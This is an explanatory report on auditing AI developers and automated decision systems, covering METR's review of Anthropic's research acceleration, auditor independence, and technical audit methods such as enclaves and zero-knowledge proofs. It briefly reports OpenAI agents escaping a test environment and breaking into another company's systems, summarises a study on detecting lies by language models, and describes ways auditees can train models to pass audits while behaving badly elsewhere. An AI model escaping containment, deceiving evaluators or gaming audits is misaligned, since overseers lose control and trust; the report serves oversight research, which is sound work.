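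According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took just over eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR compared recent progress with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

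| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A reader can check that the overall judgement is consistent with the main estimate, and METR discloses that other choices give lower and higher figures. METR suggests that the result of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. A researcher could roughly repeat the audit using published scores for Anthropic's public models, but this would miss the models that only Anthropic's staff use.

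METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, which is much broader than the categories of redaction it announced in October.

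METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot judge whether they would have interpreted it the same way. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot easily test its judgement that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

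People have relied on the report anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says it led many people to expect very powerful AI sooner. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.) Their confidence depends largely on METR's reputation, since the published evidence is compatible with anything from slight acceleration to nearly a tripling.

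### What inside access revealed

The strongest argument for such access is that METR found problems that no reader of the public documents could have found. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a public report on the risks from its models that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic wrote there that the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible.

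METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it did not show how close the figure was to two. If a framework set a limit of 2, an uncertain estimate of 1.97 would not establish which side of the limit the company was on.

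METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An Illinois auditor will have to make the same kind of judgement about whether a company followed its own rules.

An earlier review shows that a self-assessment can reach the right conclusion on poor evidence. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of people who used the model and had counted one missing answer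 as a "no".

A small sample can matter more than such a mistake. If 15 people say a model could not replace a researcher and a sixteenth leaves the question blank, counting the blank as a "no" changes the result from 0 "yes" answers out of 15 to 0 out of 16. Either way, the true share of similar staff who would say "yes" could be as high as 17 or 18 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. METR also criticised the survey's wording and its limited choice of answers.

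METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic's report got wrong before METR intervened.

### Money and social ties

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to be an effective check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

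METR's reviews are evidence that it won't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. METR rejected the reasoning in one report, questioned a threshold decision in another and disclosed how much evidence the company had removed. But Gyges's point about authority still stands, because Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and can withdraw it. The Illinois law will require developers to have an auditor, but they will still be able to replace one they dislike.

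The lack of payment removes one conflict of interest, though METR received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Unpaid work depends on donors and may be hard to extend to every developer. SecureBio takes payment for some assessments to cover its costs. It never makes payment depend on the results, and it discloses in each public report whether it was paid.

Anthropic pays Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. If several developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the auditors, no company could reward a favourable report with another contract. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*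 (2026).

An evaluator has a different conflict of interest if the developer might buy it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He describes Goodfire's work at OpenAI as closer to contracting than to auditing. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a certifier should not count it as an independent audit without much more information about the relationship.

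### Whether it is too early for standards

Both companies say no standards exist for embedded evaluation. OpenAI wants to use its pilots to help establish best practices, which implies that detailed rules should wait until people have more experience.

The case for waiting is that the tests change quickly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots and only asked them questions. A standard based on those tests would have been poorly suited to agents that can use tools and break into computer networks. In November 2026 METR published a report whose title describes AI research abilities as "getting harder to measure". An auditor required to use last year's tests might certify a model for passing one that was too easy or irrelevant. Detailed rules could also be expensive for smaller developers, as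 Desai acknowledges.

Waiting risks letting developers choose auditors, scopes and terms that suit them. This concern is realistic, since researchers found no case of an auditor publishing a failing result for a hiring tool in New York. A frontier developer has even more to gain from a lenient auditor, because a critical report could delay a valuable product. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

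The argument about speed applies much more to tests than to these terms. New kinds of models do not change the reasons for disclosing who paid the auditor, who approved the staff, which requests for access the developer refused and how much it redacted. Auditors could adopt common rules on these points now. Transluce already plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. All audits could also follow the same rules for keeping evaluation logs, even when the tests differ.

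The EU's platform audits show that common terms alone would not make the verdicts comparable. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A reasonable compromise would be to require a few common tests with some secret questions, replace them on a fixed schedule, and let auditors add their own.

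Someone would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, the US board that oversees financial auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could also decide what "generally accepted auditing standards" means for frontier AI. If nobody has settled this by January 2028, each Illinois auditor will have to choose a standard, and the Attorney General may have to judge whether it was good enough.

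## Checking an audit when the model and data stay secret

Outsiders cannot repeat METR's analysis of Anthropic, because the company removed much of the evidence from the published report. Outsiders also have trouble repeating more ordinary audits, because the model may be a trade secret, the records may contain people's medical or financial details, and test questions lose their value once developers can train on them.

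### How much access an auditor needs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which means submitting inputs of their choice and seeing the outputs, but not the model's internals. Evidence gathered this way clearly comes from the system itself, and the same test works after the developer changes the model's design, but such evidence cannot show whether the developer followed good practice.

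In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much further access helps and whether anything can replace it. They varied three resources: access (how much of the model's internals the auditor sees), data (how many queries the auditor can make), and computing power. The auditor trains a small neural network, called a probe, to perform each audit, and the probe's size represents computing power. The researchers scored the probe for every combination of resources and drew curves through the combinations that scored equally well. If a curve connects a combination with much access and little data to one with little access and much data, an auditor can make up for less access with more data.

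| Audit task | Models audited | Could data or computing power replace access? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | Largely |
| Detect when a developer passes off the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | No, if the auditor sees only predictions |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Partly |

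For the fairness gap, seeing inside the model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 with the larger probes. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs more outputs. When selection rates are near 50 per cent, the standard error of a directly calculated gap falls from about 0.10 with 50 people in each group to about 0.01 with 5,000. The study allowed at most 100 queries per estimate, so an auditor who can make thousands would probably gain even less from seeing inside the model.

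Access mattered far more when the developer was cheating. In this task, the dishonest developer is asked about one applicant but returns the model's decision on a similar one. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. With predictions alone, the probe's score stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the auditor made. Adding the model's raw scores and all its internal layers raised the average to about 0.69, but the probe still made many mistakes.

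For detecting lies, 3,000 transcripts without internal access gave a score of 0.90, slightly worse than 100 transcripts with one internal layer (0.92). Combining 3,000 transcripts with that layer gave 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. For Mistral, however, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. When the probes were tested on kinds of lies absent from their training data, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An auditor with excellent access could therefore report a high detection rate but still be poor at detecting a new kind of lie.

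The classifiers had only five input features and were trained on artificial data, so a regulator should not copy the exchange rates into a rule. The more general finding is that the access an auditor needs depends on the question and on whether the auditee might be lying.

### What limited data does to a fairness audit

An auditee can also restrict the data. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend and one predicting whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They compared audits on complete data with audits on the kinds of data that organisations tend to release:

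| What the auditor receives | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|
| Totals for each group, with random noise added for privacy | Usually reliable |
| A small sample | With a true gap of 7 percentage points, over 10 per cent of estimates from 1,000 people favoured the wrong group, and 25 per cent of those from 500 |
| Records without an important feature | Large gaps look smaller |
| Records with 1 per cent of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | Only 72 per cent of estimates fell within the range from complete data |
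| Synthetic records that imitate real ones | Gaps look smaller or disappear |

The wrong-way results are more common than chance would produce in a single random sample, probably because the simulation also retrained the model and resampled the data many times.

The noisy totals are a good option for a simple fairness audit. In a sample of 1,000, the researchers could add noise averaging about two people per count without misleading the auditor. The totals reveal little about any individual, but the auditor cannot break them down in new ways or find out who is missing from them.

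Synthetic data is more dangerous because it looks like a full set of individual records. Data from all four generators in the study understated real disparities, and data from one made the groups look equal regardless of the actual disparity. An auditee could appear cooperative by handing over such a file while hiding the problem, perhaps unknowingly.

### Running the audit inside a secure enclave

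An enclave is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to let a developer and an auditor test a model without revealing their secrets to each other:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the audit code and the test questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a hash of the software together with the key.
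3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted code and questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the code on the model and releases one overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

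Customers can later use the model through another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the audited model's. The enclave also signs each answer, so a customer can prove which model produced it.

The prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's enclaves, without a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, which is 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on a comparable processor without an enclave and about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the processor without an enclave to the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that chips combining enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

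Because memory was limited, the researchers compressed the model to four bits per weight. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the 16-bit version on a GPU. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. A similar change, from strict FP32 to FP8, reversed a fairness verdict in Zhang and Chu's employment audit.

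Releasing only one number can also hide a problem. If the CV-screening model gives 25 garbled replies and the code leaves them out, the enclave will sign an impact ratio of 0.80 and nobody will see the replies. The agreed code should therefore also release the number of people in each group, the number selected and the number of garbled replies.

Everyone has to trust the chip's maker. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) cites Foreshadow and Plundervolt, two attacks that defeated Intel's enclaves. Repeating the audit on several makers' chips would make a false result harder to produce. But each additional enclave would also hold the secrets, and breaking any one of them could expose the model or the test.

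### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. It lets the auditee convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be "The model we sealed on Monday has an impact ratio of at least 0.80 on these 400 applications."

The seal is a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights and a random value. It reveals nothing about the weights, and the auditee cannot later claim that it sealed a different model. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

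1. After receiving the commitment, the auditor chooses the test data.
2. The auditee runs the model and expresses every step of the calculation as equations between whole numbers.
3. Software encodes the equations as polynomials, and the auditor checks them at a random point. Many systems use a hash to pick the point, so that the two sides do not have to be online together.
4. The auditee masks its answers with random numbers, so the auditor learns nothing about the weights.

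A single random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the auditee falsifies a step, its polynomial will differ from the correct one almost everywhere. With a degree of 1,000 and a point chosen from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, the chance that the false polynomial passes is at most

1,000 / 2¹²⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³⁵

Real systems combine many such checks, so their total error is larger but still negligible.

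Fairness metrics are fairly easy to express in this form. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) reduces accuracy to one weighted count, demographic parity to four and equalized odds to eight. In the hiring example, the four counts are 200 men, 100 men selected, 200 women and 70 women selected. To test the four-fifths rule without dividing, the proof has to establish that

70 × 200 ≥ 0.8 × 100 × 200

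The left side is 14,000 and the right side is 16,000, so the auditee cannot produce a valid proof that the tool meets the rule.

### What proofs cost, and how large the models are

Researchers have recently moved from proofs about small classifiers to proofs about some very large language models. Uddin and colleagues proved a demographic-parity gap on real mortgage applications. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed proofs of how well a language model does on text the auditor selects. These proofs can include a fairness gap between two sets of text. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) produced proofs for complete language-model replies and also described FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *Maverick* (2026) reports how long FlashProve takes to produce a single proof.

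| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues | A lending model | The gap on 32,768 applications | Under 4 seconds for each of 32 batches |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | The model's error on 512 tokens of text | 131 seconds |
| Solberg | 32 billion parameters | A 4,096-token prompt and reply | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | The next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds |

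These times are not directly comparable. Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof but added up separate benchmarks of the model's parts on artificial inputs. Their figure also leaves out the commitment, which would take about half an hour for the largest model but has to be made only once. Solberg's system suits models that anyone can download, because it does not hide the weights and a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

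FlashProve hides the weights, and it is faster when it proves 24 prompts together. At its reported speed of 111 tokens per second, a hiring audit with 400 applications of 1,024 tokens each and one-word answers would take about an hour on one H100 GPU, which is affordable for an annual audit. Proving every answer from a busy chatbot would be much more expensive, since *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a prompt as an ordinary server takes to process it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of a model's layers, but its test on a 70-billion-parameter model was a single run.

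The proofs from these systems cover a copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies normally run models in floating point. Solberg's copy of a 32-billion-parameter model chose a different next token from the original at 13.7 per cent of positions in a test text. FlashProve's copy disagreed with the original at 6.8 or 9.4 per cent of positions, depending on the text. An audit of the copy may therefore not hold for the model customers use, unless the company uses the copy for its real decisions.

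Song proposes checking random parts of the normal floating-point run instead, with an allowance for rounding. This avoids the copy but gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and therefore more computation.

### How to cheat with a valid proof

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, built models that could pass cryptographic audits while behaving badly outside the audit. In their example, an insurer that wants to deny claims must pass an accuracy test whose cases it has seen. It puts those cases in its training data with the correct answers, then adds slightly altered copies of each one labelled "deny". The resulting model gets the test cases right and denies almost everyone else. In one experiment, a model scored over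 99 per cent on the audit data and under 30 per cent on new cases of the same kind.

A fairness audit is vulnerable to the same trick. The auditee can train the model to make random decisions on the test cases, so that both groups have similar selection rates, and to decide by group membership in all other cases.

Proving that the training followed the rules doesn't help, because the insurer trained its model correctly on dishonest data. Common statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data can also fail, because the insurer can add more copies of the audit cases until the two look alike. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. Three of those papers gave too little detail for a firm verdict but suggested using public test data, which would make their schemes vulnerable.

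This can be fixed if the auditee commits to the model first and the auditor then tests it on fresh data that was not used to build it. Liang and colleagues use this order. If the auditee sees the test questions, the auditor can use them only once, because the auditee can prepare its next model for them.

Other weaknesses need different checks:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the auditee use the same model for real decisions? | Demand a proof or signed enclave statement for randomly chosen decisions |
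| Did the auditee pick favourable records? | Have it commit to all its records before an unpredictable random number selects the sample |
| Did it alter or remove records before committing? | Compare them with records that someone else holds |
| Did someone code the data wrongly? | Publish the cleaning rules and let a person inspect the data |
| Is the metric right for the purpose? | No technical check; someone has to judge the reasons in the metric record |

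Random checks of real decisions can detect even infrequent use of a different model. Suppose an employer secretly uses one for 5 per cent of applicants. If a regulator demands proofs for 100 past decisions chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of those applicants is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The regulator needs a complete list of decisions to choose from, and the employer must not be able to predict the choice. A proof or signed statement would also stop the developer in Goyal and colleagues' study from passing off one applicant's result as another's, because it ties each output to its input.

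It is harder to check how records are selected. Uddin and colleagues designed a scheme in which a bank commits to its full dataset and an examiner's random number then picks the sample. Their demonstration used a fixed, published number instead, so a real bank could have known in advance which records the examiner would see. Even the full scheme cannot reveal records that the bank deleted before committing. Likewise, it would not reveal the 25 rejected women missing from the employer's file, and the proof of a 0.80 impact ratio would still be valid. To find the missing women, the auditor would need another source, such as the job site that forwarded the applications.

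The mortgage study also shows how a proof can fail to catch an honest mistake. The records contained a placeholder code that the software treated as a real value, which distorted the fairness gap. The researchers noticed only because the code also interfered with the proving software. They traced the cause and published a rule for cleaning the data. A less extreme placeholder might not have interfered, and they would then have had a valid proof of an incorrect fairness gap.

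### A reviewer with confidential access

The organisational alternative is to let a trusted person read the complete working papers and keep the details secret. US bank supervision already works similarly, with banks giving examiners or outside validators their test results and reports, and sometimes their models and data. Uddin and colleagues describe this as slow, typically taking about three months, and point out that each new reader could leak the details. They are proposing a replacement, so they have a reason to stress the drawbacks.

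Zaccour and colleagues support giving auditors privileged access under secure conditions. They cite the Digital Services Act as a model because it protects confidential information mainly when companies publish the audit, rather than by limiting what the auditor can see.

A good reviewer can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, as Barenstein did with the COMPAS data. An enclave running fixed code on the same data would have returned the wrong reoffending rate with a valid signature. A reviewer can also ask why the auditor chose a metric, or phone an employer whose totals look odd.

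But the terms of confidential access can limit what a reviewer is able to check. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation was by three METR researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. To avoid such limits, an oversight body could appoint the reviewer, who would choose the questions and publish a list of the documents they had read and any they were refused.

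The three approaches ask outsiders to trust different people and have different blind spots:

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Confidential reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what outsiders must trust | The chip's maker and the software | The mathematics and the software | The reviewer and whoever appointed them |
| Who sees the secret model | Nobody except its developer | Nobody except its developer | The reviewer, if the terms allow it |
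| Main cost | Slower computing | Much slower computing | Skilled people's time |
| Can it reveal an unplanned problem? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Can it cover every later decision? | Yes | Yes, at a high price | No |

For a single annual fairness audit, a confidential reviewer is usually better, because the most likely faults lie in the data, the code and the metric. Enclaves and proofs are more useful when the same test must run many times. A reviewer could examine the code, the cleaning rules and the source of the data once. The company could then run the approved test in an enclave, on fresh data from the auditor, each time it changes the model. Customers would get a signed result for the current version without waiting for another review.
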